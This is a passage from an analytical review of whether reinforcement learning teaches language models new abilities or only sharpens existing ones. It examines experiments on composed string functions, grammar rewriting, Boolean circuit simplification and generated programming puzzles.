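The size of this gap is surprising, since online RFT and reinforcement learning update a model in the same direction under the ideal conditions that Abdulsalam and colleagues describe. The RFT here was far from those conditions because it used only six rounds of fresh samples and a learning rate 20 times that of the reinforcement learning.

RFT may also do poorly because it doesn't penalise failures. Several of the functions often leave a string unchanged. For example, `func_4` reverses the order of words, so it has no effect on a single word, and `func_16` has no effect on a string without adjacent repeats. A model that skips one of the two functions will therefore sometimes be right, and RFT trains it to imitate those answers. Reinforcement learning also rewards them, but it can penalise the skips that fail. This is speculative, but it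 would explain RFT's poor result even at Level 2.

The comparison doesn't rule out teaching a model to combine skills by imitation. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, taught a 2-billion-parameter model 119 single Bash commands, then had it predict the command for each step of a longer task. They joined the predictions into pipelines of two to four commands and fine-tuned the model on those, without reinforcement learning. The model then averaged 88% on test pipelines of two to six commands, but only 46% when none of the commands had appeared in the training pipelines. Their method guaranteed that the training pipelines had the right structure, whereas RFT had to rely on whatever structure the model produced.

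### Many attempts per problem

At Levels 1 and 2, the pass@k curves show the sharpening pattern that Yue and colleagues found. From Level 3 onward, the pattern reverses. At Level 5, the trained model's lead over the starting model grows from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. The model trained only on single functions stays close to the starting model at almost every level. At Levels 7 and 8, even the best model solves only a few of the 256 problems, so those curves are weak evidence either way.

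Sharpening can also produce a gap that widens with more attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The gap is a tenth of a percentage point at one attempt and 63 points at 1,024, and it closes only after several hundred thousand attempts. Yuan and colleagues stop at about a thousand because they consider larger budgets impractical. At that budget, their Level 5 result counts as capability expansion.

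The better argument for a new ability is that the training data contained no problem above Level 2. The model never received a reward for a correct Level 5 answer, so training can't have worked by directly reinforcing rare correct answers at that level. It must have strengthened something more general that both Level 2 and longer problems require. The support argument doesn't account for this kind of indirect effect.

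A defender of sharpening can still reply that the starting model already had the general procedure. It solved some Level 2 problems, and in at least some of those answers it presumably worked through both functions in order. On this account, training made the model use that procedure more often, which let it solve longer chains. If so, training both sharpened an existing procedure and expanded the set of problems the model could solve.

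### How the mistakes changed

Yuan and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, sort answers to Level 3 problems by type of mistake. For the starting model, the RFT model and the model trained on single functions, more than half of the answers ignored the composition, for instance by working through one function and stopping. More than 35% misinterpreted how the functions were combined. The model trained on Level 2 problems never ignored the composition. It got 28.1% of the problems right, and its main failure, at 55%, was to work out the composition correctly but get an individual function wrong.

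One of the published examples asks for `func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))`, which means removing the vowels, doubling each letter, then alternating lower and upper case to get "hHtTkK". The starting model applied only one function, using the wrong definition for it, and answered "hToEk". The model trained on single functions left out the doubling and answered "hTk". The model trained on Level 2 problems first doubled the letters of the original string, then started over by removing the vowels first and got the correct answer.

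The labels somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because an answer counts as a single-function error only if the model handled the composition correctly. The other models may make just as many single-function errors, which go uncounted when the composition is also wrong. The change in composition errors is still hard to explain as better formatting or luckier guessing.

Accuracy also falls with depth faster than errors on single functions would predict. If errors were independent, a model that scores 64% at Level 2 would be right about 80% of the time per function and would score 51% at Level 3. The actual score was 27%. Part of the cause may be the strings themselves. *Debugging code world models* (2026) used the same dataset to test models that predict what a program will do, keeping only 15 functions that the models handled well singly (95.3% on average). Accuracy still fell sharply as the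 chains grew, although the same models reliably combined functions on other types of data. The low scores at Level 4 and above may therefore understate how well a model has learned to combine functions.

### Transfer to arithmetic

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the ability carries over to Countdown, the arithmetic task that Park and colleagues also used. At Level 3, the model might have to make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). They prepared a second starting model whose first stage of training covered Countdown's component skills as well as the string functions, then ran reinforcement learning on string problems only.

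| First stage | Reinforcement learning on strings | Countdown Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strings only | Levels 1 and 2 | fails completely |
| Strings and Countdown | none | about 17% |
| Strings and Countdown | Level 1 only | about 20% |
| Strings and Countdown | Levels 1 and 2 | about 35% |

At Level 4, the last of these models reached about 6% and the others were close to zero. Practice combining string functions thus roughly doubled accuracy on an arithmetic task, but only for a model that already had the underlying arithmetic skills. Yuan and colleagues call the transferred ability a "meta-skill".

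The comparison between the last two rows rules out the explanation that any reinforcement learning on strings would help with Countdown, but it doesn't show that the transferred ability is composition. The starting model typically failed on string problems by stopping too early, and a habit of continuing until every part of a problem is finished would also help with Countdown. Countdown also requires searching among possible expressions, whereas string problems specify every step. Because the Countdown results are average accuracies, they can't show whether the model solved problems it couldn't solve before or became more reliable on those it could.

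The published claim about transfer has also become narrower. In the abstract of their 2025 preprint, Yuan and colleagues describe a model that had never trained on any compositional problem in the target task. In the abstract of the version accepted at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they write that it had never trained on such problems "with RL". The simplest Countdown problem combines two numbers, so whether the first stage included compositional problems depends on whether combining two numbers counts as composition.

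### The "reranking illusion"

Earlier studies found only sharpening, a conclusion that Yuan and colleagues call a "reranking illusion" and explain in two ways. First, benchmarks mix problems of different difficulty and kind, so the average can hide progress on one skill. If 90% of a benchmark consisted of problems that both models solve within 1,024 attempts and 10% of problems like those at Level 5, a 25-point gain on the hard ones would raise the overall score by only 2.5 points. Second, training gives a model little incentive to learn to combine skills if it can already solve the training problems or if those problems don't require combining skills. They suggest that *OMEGA* found so little transfer to combined skills because its training contained no composed problems.

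Their curves support the argument, because the same trained model produces the sharpening pattern at Levels 1 and 2 and the opposite pattern at higher levels. Anyone who tested only the easy levels would have concluded that training taught nothing new.

However, it doesn't fully explain the earlier results. Yue and colleagues' run on olympiad problems left plenty of room for expansion, but none appeared. Wu and colleagues counted individual problems instead of averaging over them and still found more losses than gains. The argument about incentives explains these results better. The olympiad problems came without a series of easier ones designed to teach a missing way of combining steps, whereas Level 2 string problems serve that purpose for Level 3.

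### Was combining functions new to the model?

Llama-3.1's pretraining data almost certainly contained many nested function calls, since they are common in computer code, so the general idea of feeding one function's output into another was not new to the model. But the starting model couldn't reliably do this with functions that were identified only by number, without their code in the prompt. A useful check would be to give the original Llama model the same chains with the code visible. If it solved Level 3 problems well, reinforcement learning would have connected a familiar procedure to newly learned functions, which is a smaller achievement than learning to compose.

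Fine-tuning in the first stage may have suppressed a habit of composing functions that Llama already had, and reinforcement learning in the second stage may have restored it. The first stage made two passes over about 116,000 examples in which the right response was always to work out one function and stop. Doing the same on longer problems was the starting model's most common mistake. This explanation is a conjecture, not a published finding. One could test it by mixing unrelated multi-step problems into the first stage and seeing whether the later gains shrink.

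*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reuses 24 of the string functions and provides some indirect evidence. In its experiments, fine-tuning on worked examples that chained two and three functions generalised better than fine-tuning on single functions, even when the test problems had only one function. This fits the idea that training only on single functions leaves a model performing poorly.

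Their main experiment shows that undoing a harmful first stage can't be the whole explanation for the gains from reinforcement learning. Its first stage used only chains of three functions, so it taught composition and can't have taught the model to stop after one function. The fine-tuned model still solved only 4.8% of unseen chains of four. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning on single functions, it solved 14.8%. After 300 steps on chains of three instead, it solved 42.6%.

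It could still be part of the explanation, because fine-tuning on chains also seems to make the model partly memorise particular combinations. In another of Kong and colleagues' runs, the fine-tuned model scored 83% on chains of three that it had seen and 22% on new ones. Reinforcement learning raised those figures to 98% and 55%.

### Related experiments

Yuan and colleagues' training and test data are public on Hugging Face. Most follow-up work has changed the set-up instead of repeating it, which shows where the result is fragile.

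The case is weaker for functions that were absent from the composed training problems. Kong and colleagues removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning and then tested chains that contained them. Accuracy was consistently lower than with the full set. Adding the eight back as single-function problems improved accuracy little on deeper chains, while adding chains that used them restored much of the loss. Yuan and colleagues' model did combine functions it had never practised combining, so some of the ability is general. But part of what training teaches seems specific to particular functions and the ones they are combined with.

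The clearest conflict is with *Select and Improve*, in which models that knew the separate sub-problems but had seen no two-part chains gained nothing from reinforcement learning. The most likely explanation is that they lacked a reward signal, because they trained directly on chains of three to five parts. Yuan and colleagues trained on chains of two, which their starting model sometimes got right. *Select and Improve* also used smaller models (1.5 billion parameters against 8 billion) and fewer rollouts per problem (8 against 16), which could also explain the difference.

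Shin and colleagues observed such a stall. They trained a small six-layer network on chains of one and two string functions, then trained it by reinforcement learning on chains of five. It never sampled a correct answer, even with twice the sampling budget, so it received no reward. After they briefly fine-tuned it on five-function answers assembled from its own predictions for each step, only 77% of which were right, reinforcement learning began to improve it steadily. The network had already practised two-function chains, so some experience of composition wasn't enough when the training problems were too long.

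The results also seem to extend to ordinary mathematics, though the evidence is weaker. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the second depends on the first, and trained models of four sizes on them. On chains of three problems, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original problems alone, and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%. But the models without composed training already solved 40% to 70% of these chains, so the gains may reflect only greater reliability.

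## How new shortcuts form: rewriting rules and Boolean circuits

Yuan and colleagues could not know everything Llama had seen in pretraining, but Abdulsalam and colleagues generated all of their small model's pretraining data. The data consist of strings of letters and steps that rewrite them, so a program can check every step the model writes. After reinforcement learning, the model merged several rewrites into single steps of a kind absent from its pretraining data. It also solved kinds of problem on which the starting model failed 1,024 times. However, the experiment limits answer length, which alone rules out many solutions the starting model might otherwise have found.

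### The rewriting task

The rules, which together form a grammar, replace one letter with a longer string. Three of them are enough for an example:

```
a → bc
b → dff
c → ae
```

Replacing a letter with one of its strings is an expansion, and the reverse is a contraction. The full grammar has 20 letters, each with one to three strings of two to six letters. No two rules share a string, so any string that matches a rule contracts to exactly one letter. The pretraining data are chains of 5 to 50 random expansions and contractions, weighted toward contractions but with no goal.

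For reinforcement learning, a program starts from a single letter and expands it several times. The model must then contract the result back to that letter, writing each step as the old string, the action and the new string. For "dffae", which comes from "a", a full solution looks like this:

```
dffae | 0 2 C b>dff | bae
bae   | 1 2 C c>ae  | bc
bc    | 0 1 C a>bc  | a
```

The middle column gives the first and last positions of the letters to replace, a C for contraction, and the rule. Because the rules are known, a program can sort every contraction the model writes into one of four kinds:

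| Kind of step | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | bae → bc | applies one rule |
| Macro | bae → a | applies several rules in sequence, each using the result of the last |
| Parallel | dffae → bc | applies independent rules at the same time |
| Spurious | bae → b | matches no valid combination of contractions |

The pretraining data contained only primitive steps. Macro and parallel steps are valid shortcuts, and either kind shortens the solution above from three lines to two.

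Shortcuts matter because an answer can have at most 256 tokens, and each line of the answer repeats the whole string. Difficulty 1 problems can be solved in primitive steps within the limit. At Difficulty 2 the shortest such solution is one step too long, at Difficulty 3 it is two steps too long, and so on. The training mix was 60% Difficulty 1 and 20% each of Difficulties 2 and 3, and the tests went up to Difficulty 6.

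The model gets a reward of 1 if the lines have the right format, each line starts from the string that ended the previous one, and the last string is the right letter. The reward doesn't depend on whether the steps follow the grammar, so a model that jumped straight from the starting string to a random letter would pass about once in 20 attempts. Checking the steps separately is therefore essential.

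### What the trained model could solve

Abdulsalam and colleagues tested the starting model on 80 new problems in five groups of 16, ordered by difficulty. It solved the following numbers of problems:

| Attempts per problem | All 80 | Easiest group | Second | Third | Two hardest groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

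Before training with GRPO, the model solved 17.5% of the problems with 1,024 attempts. It solved none of the 32 hardest, which were more difficult than anything in the training mix. After training, it solved problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts, which counts as capability expansion at this sampling budget and length limit.

A sampling setting may have made the starting model look weaker. During training, the model could choose only among the five most probable tokens at each position. If the test used the same setting, the starting model had exactly zero probability of producing some solutions, however many attempts it made. The support argument would then apply literally, and training could have reached those solutions only indirectly, through what the model learned from other answers.

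RFT on the same kinds of problem improved faster at first, especially on the easier problems, but soon levelled off. GRPO improved more slowly but for longer, and eventually overtook RFT, with the largest lead on the hardest problems.

### The order in which shortcuts appeared

At first, nearly all the steps in GRPO's successful answers were primitive. The model was getting better at contracting strings one rule at a time, which is enough for Difficulty 1. Macro steps began to increase around iteration 5,000, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered primitive steps. Parallel steps appeared later and became steadily more common.

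The model also reused its shortcuts. The number of newly discovered macro rules peaked around iteration 10,000, and by the end of training most macro steps repeated a rule from an earlier checkpoint. The model is therefore unlikely to have solved hard problems just by happening to skip steps correctly each time. Training with RFT also produced some macro rules, but fewer, and the model reused them less.

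The first macro steps may have come from skipped lines. If the model omits "bc" between "bae" and "a", the result is a valid macro step. For individual steps, training may therefore have amplified rare skips that the starting model already made, which would fit the sharpening view. But solving a hard problem takes several suitable shortcuts in one answer, and the starting model did not manage this in the two hardest groups. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplied weak ingredients rather than a finished strategy that training only had to reinforce.

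### Why GRPO kept the valid shortcuts

RFT produced many non-primitive steps, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain why it fell behind. But many of those steps were spurious, and the spurious share stayed high throughout training. Under GRPO, spurious steps stayed rare while valid shortcuts became more common. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by working out how each method treats a feature of an answer, such as a particular shortcut.

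Suppose the feature appears in k⁺ of the n successes and k⁻ of the failures in a group of G rollouts. Adding up the advantages of those rollouts gives GRPO's net push on the feature, where the two square roots are the sizes of the advantages for a success and a failure:

push = k⁺ √((G−n)/n) − k⁻ √(n/(G−n))

Taking out the common factor √(n(G−n)) leaves

push = √(n(G−n)) × ( k⁺/n − k⁻/(G−n) )

The factor in front is positive whenever the group contains both successes and failures, so the sign depends on the term in brackets, which is the feature's share among the successes minus its share among the failures.

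In a group of eight answers with two successes, a spurious step might appear in one success and five of the six failures. Its share is then 1/2 among the successes and 5/6 among the failures, a difference of −1/3. Multiplying this by the factor in front, √12 or about 3.46, gives a push of about −1.15, so GRPO makes the step less likely. RFT trains only on the two successes, so it copies the spurious step from one of them along with the useful steps in that answer.

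"Copies" slightly overstates the contrast, because the model used the spurious step in six of the eight rollouts and only one of RFT's two training examples contains it. Fitting those examples exactly would lower the step's frequency from 75% to 50%. Since the two methods agree under ideal conditions, Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the later gap to RFT repeatedly imitating small sets of accepted answers, without failures to counteract the bad steps in them. The derivation is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't predict the size of the gap, and it leaves out the KL penalty and the clipping that limits the size of each update.

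Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence that failures matter. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B either by rewarding only its successes or by penalising only its failures. Rewarding successes raised first-attempt accuracy, but the model solved fewer problems than the starting model when given more than eight attempts. Penalising failures improved on the starting model for most numbers of attempts and at least roughly matched it at 256. However, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mirage or Method?* that training on failures alone helped mainly on tasks a model was already good at, while ordinary reinforcement learning also worked on other tasks.

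Imitation can also teach valid shortcuts if the training examples are selected to favour them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, first trained Llama 2 on full solutions to algebra problems written in invented symbols, then asked it to use one step fewer. Only 8% of these shorter answers were correct. They added the correct ones to the training data and repeated the process, and eventually more than 90% were correct. After five rounds, a model trained on the resulting data also did slightly better on problems with more variables than it had seen in training (91% against 86%), using fewer steps. RFT may therefore have been weak in the grammar experiment partly because it accepted any answer that ended correctly within the limit, and most of its training problems didn't need a shortcut.

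### What pretraining had to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues then changed the pretraining data to see what the shortcuts depend on. The generator has a setting, ρ, that multiplies the weight of every available contraction. If a string allows three expansions and one contraction with equal base weights, the chance of a contraction is 1/4 when ρ = 1 and 4/7 when ρ = 4. A higher ρ makes contractions more common and produces longer runs of them in the data.

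Models pretrained with a low ρ never reliably developed macro or parallel steps during reinforcement learning. Models pretrained with a higher ρ developed more shortcuts and developed them earlier. To test whether the frequency of contractions or their chaining was responsible, the researchers built a control dataset with about as many contractions as the ρ = 2 data but fewer consecutive ones. The model pretrained on it behaved much like the ρ = 1 model. Shortcuts therefore required consecutive contractions in the pretraining data, not just frequent ones.

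This has two possible explanations. A macro step compresses a run of contractions, so a model that has seen few runs may have little to compress. Alternatively, practice with runs may help the starting model finish more of the easy problems, giving it more rewards to learn from. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving the control model easier training problems, so that both models begin with the same success rate. If the control model still developed no shortcuts, a shortage of rewards would not be the reason.

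### Boolean circuits

The grammar is artificial and the model is small, so Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a similar test on Qwen3-4B, an existing language model. The task was to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through logic gates. One of the gates is exclusive or (⊕), which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Here is a two-gate circuit:

```
g1 = B ⊕ B
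g2 = A ⊕ g1
```

Since B always matches itself, g1 is 0, so g2 is A. A primitive solution eliminates one gate per line, while a macro step goes directly from A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) to A.

Qwen3-4B's training data almost certainly included Boolean algebra, so the researchers replaced the names of the gates with meaningless tokens. They fine-tuned the model on what each token does and on eliminating single gates, but not on any of the macro patterns they later analysed. GRPO then rewarded correct final answers of up to 128 tokens. In this test, a solution counted only if every step was valid.

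With 1,024 attempts, the fine-tuned starting model solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose primitive solution fitted the limit. Four harder groups of 40 circuits required the model to compress one, two, three or four lines. With 16 attempts, the GRPO-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in these groups, respectively. Solutions made only of single-gate steps exceed the limit in all four groups, so all 57 successes used valid shortcuts. The ability was limited, however, as the success rate fell steeply with the amount of compression required, reaching a tenth in the hardest group.

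The macro patterns show how far the shortcuts generalised. In this table, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and X and Y stand for any part of a circuit.

| Pattern | Did training circuits require it? | Correct uses on test circuits where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

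Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model can't have memorised particular strings. In the third pattern, as in the first two, one part of the circuit always has the same value, so the model can remove it. This pattern is the best evidence that the model learned something general, although nine circuits is a small sample.

The last pattern, absorption, is different because neither of its gates can be simplified separately, so the model couldn't have found it by merging two single-gate eliminations. The model never used absorption. Because absorption is a standard textbook rule, one might expect the model to have used it at least sometimes if it had been recalling Boolean algebra from pretraining. Training therefore seems to have taught the model to merge steps it knew, without giving it a new operation.

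### How much of the gain is brevity?

The length limit makes the starting model's failures hard to interpret. On the hardest problems, even a model that applied every primitive rule perfectly would run out of room and score zero if it wrote out each step. So 1,024 failed attempts don't show that the model can't contract the string. The limit was probably the main obstacle in the circuit test, where the starting model solved 39 of the 40 problems that fit within it. It can't be the only obstacle in the grammar, because the starting model also failed 6 of the 16 problems in the easiest group, where the limit matters least.

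A hard length limit can teach a model to write shorter answers. Nvidia's *DLER* (2025) used truncation as its only length penalty and cut reasoning models' answers by more than 70%, with higher accuracy than earlier methods for shortening answers. Brevity can still be a real skill, since a macro step requires the model to work out an intermediate string without writing it down. But learning to solve familiar problems with shorter answers is a narrower achievement than learning to solve problems the model previously couldn't solve at any length.

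Raising the token limit for both models would test this. The pretraining sequences were 512 tokens long, so the limit could rise well above 256 without exceeding the lengths the starting model was trained on. If the starting model then solved the hard problems in primitive steps, reinforcement learning would mostly have taught it to write shorter solutions. If it still failed, reinforcement learning must also have taught the model to choose contractions that lead to the goal, which the random pretraining chains never required.

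The closest existing evidence suggests that the starting model would narrow the gap if given more tokens. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems with the same limit, the trained model beat its starting model by 34.8 percentage points. When both could use 64,000 tokens, the trained model was 30.2 points behind, because the starting model made good use of the extra tokens and the trained model rarely did. Training on Reasoning Gym puzzles instead produced a similar reversal on AIME, from 31.1 points ahead to 25.0 behind.

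Training did more than make the model stop reasoning in time. When Zavidnyi and colleagues cut the starting model off at the limit and prompted it for an answer, its accuracy rose by only 8.9 points, about a quarter of the gain from training. These results are average accuracies, though, so they are weak evidence of what either model could solve in many attempts. A valid macro step also loses no information, so there is less reason to expect the grammar model to fall behind when the limit rises.

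Raising the token limit doesn't always change the results. When *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) raised it from 1,024 to 5,120, the set of problems classed as difficult changed no more than it did when the test was repeated with the same limit. But the shorter limit had cut off fewer than 10% of the answers in that study, whereas in the hardest grammar problems it cuts off every solution made only of primitive steps.

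Training with a longer limit would instead test whether the model develops shortcuts when it doesn't need them to fit within the limit. It might, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If every step, including a shortcut, has a 5% error rate, a 20-step solution succeeds 36% of the time and a 10-step solution 60%. That is a much weaker incentive than a limit under which the longer solution always fails, so shortcuts would probably appear later and in smaller numbers.

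## The case that training can find methods the model lacked: generated puzzles

The model trained on Boolean circuits merged steps it already knew, but it never used absorption, the only pattern in the test that it couldn't have built that way. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) claims that reinforcement learning can go further and teach a model a procedure it previously couldn't carry out at all. The evidence comes from DELTA, a collection of generated programming tasks. On one kind of puzzle, set in an invented programming language, the starting model failed every test problem in 128 attempts at each, while the trained model solved them all.

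### A game turned into a programming language

Manufactoria is a Flash game from 2010 in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape, a string of colours such as RBBR (red, blue, blue, red). The factory must accept robots whose tape meets some condition and reject the rest. Sun and colleagues replaced the game's two-dimensional layout with a small text language that has two types of working node. A puller removes the first colour from the tape and sends the robot to a node that depends on that colour. A painter adds a colour to the end of the tape. The language has no variables or counters, and the only way to repeat a step is to send the robot back to an earlier node.

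This program accepts a tape if a blue is followed directly by a red somewhere on it:

```
START start:
    NEXT s0

PULLER_RB s0:
    [R] s0
    [B] s1

PULLER_RB s1:
    [R] end
    [B] s1

END end
```

A robot with the tape RBBR moves through it like this:

| Current node | Tape | Colour removed | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | RBBR | R | s0 |
| s0 | BBR | B | s1 |
| s1 | BR | B | s1 |
| s1 | R | R | end (accepted) |

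Pullers discard what they read, so the program's only memory is the node where the robot stands. Here, s1 means the last colour read was blue. A robot that starts with the tape RRB reaches s1 with an empty tape, and the factory rejects it because the program gives no route for that case.

The third row of the table is the easiest to get wrong. The second blue breaks the match that the first one began, but it may also begin a new match, so the robot has to stay at s1. A program that sent the robot back to s0 would wrongly reject RBBR.

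Sun and colleagues call problems of this kind the HAS family. Each one requires a program that accepts tapes containing a particular run of colours, such as GGRBB. A red/blue puller treats yellow, green and an empty tape alike, so for patterns with four colours the program must pass the robot to a second puller to tell them apart. The researchers sorted the 14 Manufactoria families into four difficulty tiers by the average score of four well-known models, and HAS is in the second-easiest tier. None of the four models, which included GPT-5, could solve the hardest families, where a program might have to add 8 to a binary number written in colours.

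### From no solutions to all of them

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, with 742 HAS problems for training and 100 for testing. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test case. The model's full pass rate rose from 0% at pass@128 to 100%. The training set contained only HAS problems, so the improvement can't have come from practice on another task, which is an advantage over most studies in this debate.

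Ordinary GRPO with a pass/fail reward did not improve the model, as expected from the zero-reward barrier. Sun and colleagues therefore trained in two stages, first rewarding the model for the share of test cases its program passed. Performance initially improved but levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. They then returned to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, still fewer than 1% of the model's attempts succeeded, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

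In DELTA, "grokking" means a jump in success on the training problems. The term originally described a slightly different effect, in which a small network memorised its training examples and much later began to get new ones right.

The model may have been learning during the long flat stretch. Each step covered 48 problems with 16 rollouts each, or 768 programs. If one program in 1,000 was correct, about half of the steps would have contained at least one success, and 450 steps would have contained about 350 successes. A lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, so it has a large effect on the update.

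Steady growth can also look like a sudden discovery. Suppose the success rate starts at 1 in 100,000 and the odds of success double every 45 steps. The rate is still only 1% after 450 steps, but it reaches 25% after 675 and 91% after 900. The jump may be the moment when the model discovers the key strategy, as Sun and colleagues interpret it, but the curve would look much the same if the model had found the strategy early and then used it more and more often. Reading the rare correct programs from the flat stretch would help decide between these explanations. Either way, one method solves the whole family, so a success on any pattern makes success on the others more likely. This probably explains why the model ended up solving all the problems rather than just a few.

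The jump also appeared with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS and with the original model on a related family, REGEX, though success on REGEX collapsed with further training. On a harder family, PREPEND, the same partial credit produced no complete solutions. A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 processors. The published settings list a single random seed, so there is little evidence on how much the timing of the jump varies between runs.

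### How far outside the training data?

Sun and colleagues give three reasons for regarding Manufactoria as outside the model's training data. Solutions to the original game existed only as images on old websites, so there was no text in the new language before they wrote it. They also designed new puzzles instead of reusing the game's. Finally, they argue that solving puzzles with such limited nodes requires strategies unlike those of ordinary programming.

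The first two reasons make it very unlikely that the model had ever seen a HAS solution. The third reason is doubtful for this family. A HAS program needs only pullers, which makes it a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time. Building an automaton that finds a given string inside a longer one is a standard computer science exercise, and the starting model's training data very probably included it.

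The starting model even chose this method. Sun and colleagues print its answer to a problem in which the program must accept tapes containing BRRR. The model correctly plans to simulate a finite state machine with one state for each colour matched so far. But its program rejects the robot at the first colour that doesn't fit, so it accepts only tapes that begin with BRRR. The answer lists BBRRR as an accepted tape, although the program rejects it at the second B. The printed program also seems to leave out the keyword that makes each node a puller.

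The trained model's program for the same problem handles failed matches correctly. On the tape BRRBRRR, it matches the first three colours, reads a B where it needs an R, and returns to the state for "one B matched" instead of rejecting the tape. The next three reds complete the pattern. The program also adds a yellow/green puller behind each red/blue one. When a tape runs out without a match, the robot circles between two pullers forever, which works because the game counts an endless loop as a rejection.

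Going by this pair of answers, the starting model knew the general method but failed to work out where to send the robot after a broken match and how to write the result in an unfamiliar language. One printed failure may not be typical of the thousands the model produced. A better check would be to ask the starting model for the same matcher in Python, as a table of states and without built-in string search. If it usually succeeded, training would have taught it to express a known method in a new language. That would still count as useful capability expansion, but the model would not have found a method it lacked.

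The ranking of the families suggests the same thing. HAS is in the second-easiest tier because other models, also untrained on Manufactoria, did fairly well on it from the prompt's description alone. Larger models could work out from the rules whatever the 4-billion-parameter model was missing.

### Simulating bouncing balls

DELTA's test of generalisation, BouncingSim, uses ordinary Python. The model must write a function that takes a time and returns the positions of polygon-shaped "balls" bouncing inside polygon-shaped containers. Box2D, a physics engine, supplies the correct positions. Bouncing-ball simulations were already a popular informal test of language models among programmers, so the task can't be described as outside the training data.

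The training problems cover six skills separately: a spinning ball, a rotating container, a moving container, gravity, several containers and several balls. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 1,000 problems of each kind, all at the easiest level. The model could already solve a few, so they used the pass/fail reward from the start. Success stayed close to zero and then jumped to about 70% around step 200. They then tested the model on problems that differed from its training in three ways:

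| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Same skills, same difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same skills, Easy | 50–75% |
| Same skills, Medium | 15–50% |
| Same skills, Hard | below 10% |
| Two skills combined, lowest difficulty | 60–70% |
| Periodic trajectories | near zero |

The starting model solved almost none of the combined problems, such as a moving container with gravity. After training on the separate skills but no combinations of them, the model did nearly as well on the combined problems as on the separate skills.

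In the periodic problems, the ball repeats the same back-and-forth path while the polygons around it rotate. The path repeats only if the polygons turn by the right amount during each flight. A hexagon looks the same after a turn of 60°, so if each flight takes two seconds, a rotation of 30° per second puts the sides in the same positions at every bounce. A programmer who notices this can calculate the ball's position from the cycle without simulating any collisions.

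Sun and colleagues conclude from the near-zero score that training didn't teach the model to find qualitatively new solutions. The test doesn't clearly show this, because the periodic scenes obey the same physics as all the others, and a sufficiently accurate simulator would get them right without any insight into the pattern. The failures could come from accumulated numerical errors or from unfamiliar arrangements of polygons. To show that the model failed for lack of insight, one would have to check that a correct general simulator written by a person passes the same tests.

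### Merging modules and inventing steps

The success with combined skills is surprising next to *OMEGA*, the benchmark of generated mathematics problems on which several of the same researchers had found little transfer to combinations. Its experiments used 1,000 training problems at a time and mainly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. The test then asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

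```
f(x) = x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x³ − 1)(x² + 1)
g(x) = x⁴ − 3x² − 4     = (x² − 4)(x² + 1)
```

The answer is x² + 1. The solver has to see that polynomials can have common factors, as integers can, and that factorising will find them.

Training improved the separate skills, in one case by nearly 70 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 13%. Accuracy on combinations of skills usually rose by 6 points or less, and the combination of common divisors with polynomial roots didn't improve at all. The two combinations that improved most gained 7.5 and 15 points, but most of the gain disappeared when the researchers replaced one of the skills with a related one.

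*OMEGA*'s problems that need a new strategy are harder still. One asks for a solution of

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0

The training problems reward the familiar tactic of listing the possible rational roots and trying each one. For this equation, the candidates are ±1, ±2 and ±4, and all of them fail. Substituting x = t − 2/t gives t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic in t⁵ and leads to x ≈ 0.196. The training problems give no hint of that substitution. On matrix-rank problems, the starting model solved about 70% of the versions meant to require a new approach, but reinforcement learning on the ordinary versions even lowered this by 30 percentage points.

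Sun and colleagues explain the different results by arguing that combining skills requires merging program modules in BouncingSim but inventing new steps of reasoning in *OMEGA*. This is plausible for BouncingSim. The model could learn to write a program that calculates the container's position from its speed, adds whatever gravity the scene specifies, and checks for collisions. That program would solve the moving-container problems when gravity is zero, the gravity problems when the speed is zero, and the combined problems when neither is zero, so the model wouldn't have to combine anything at test time.

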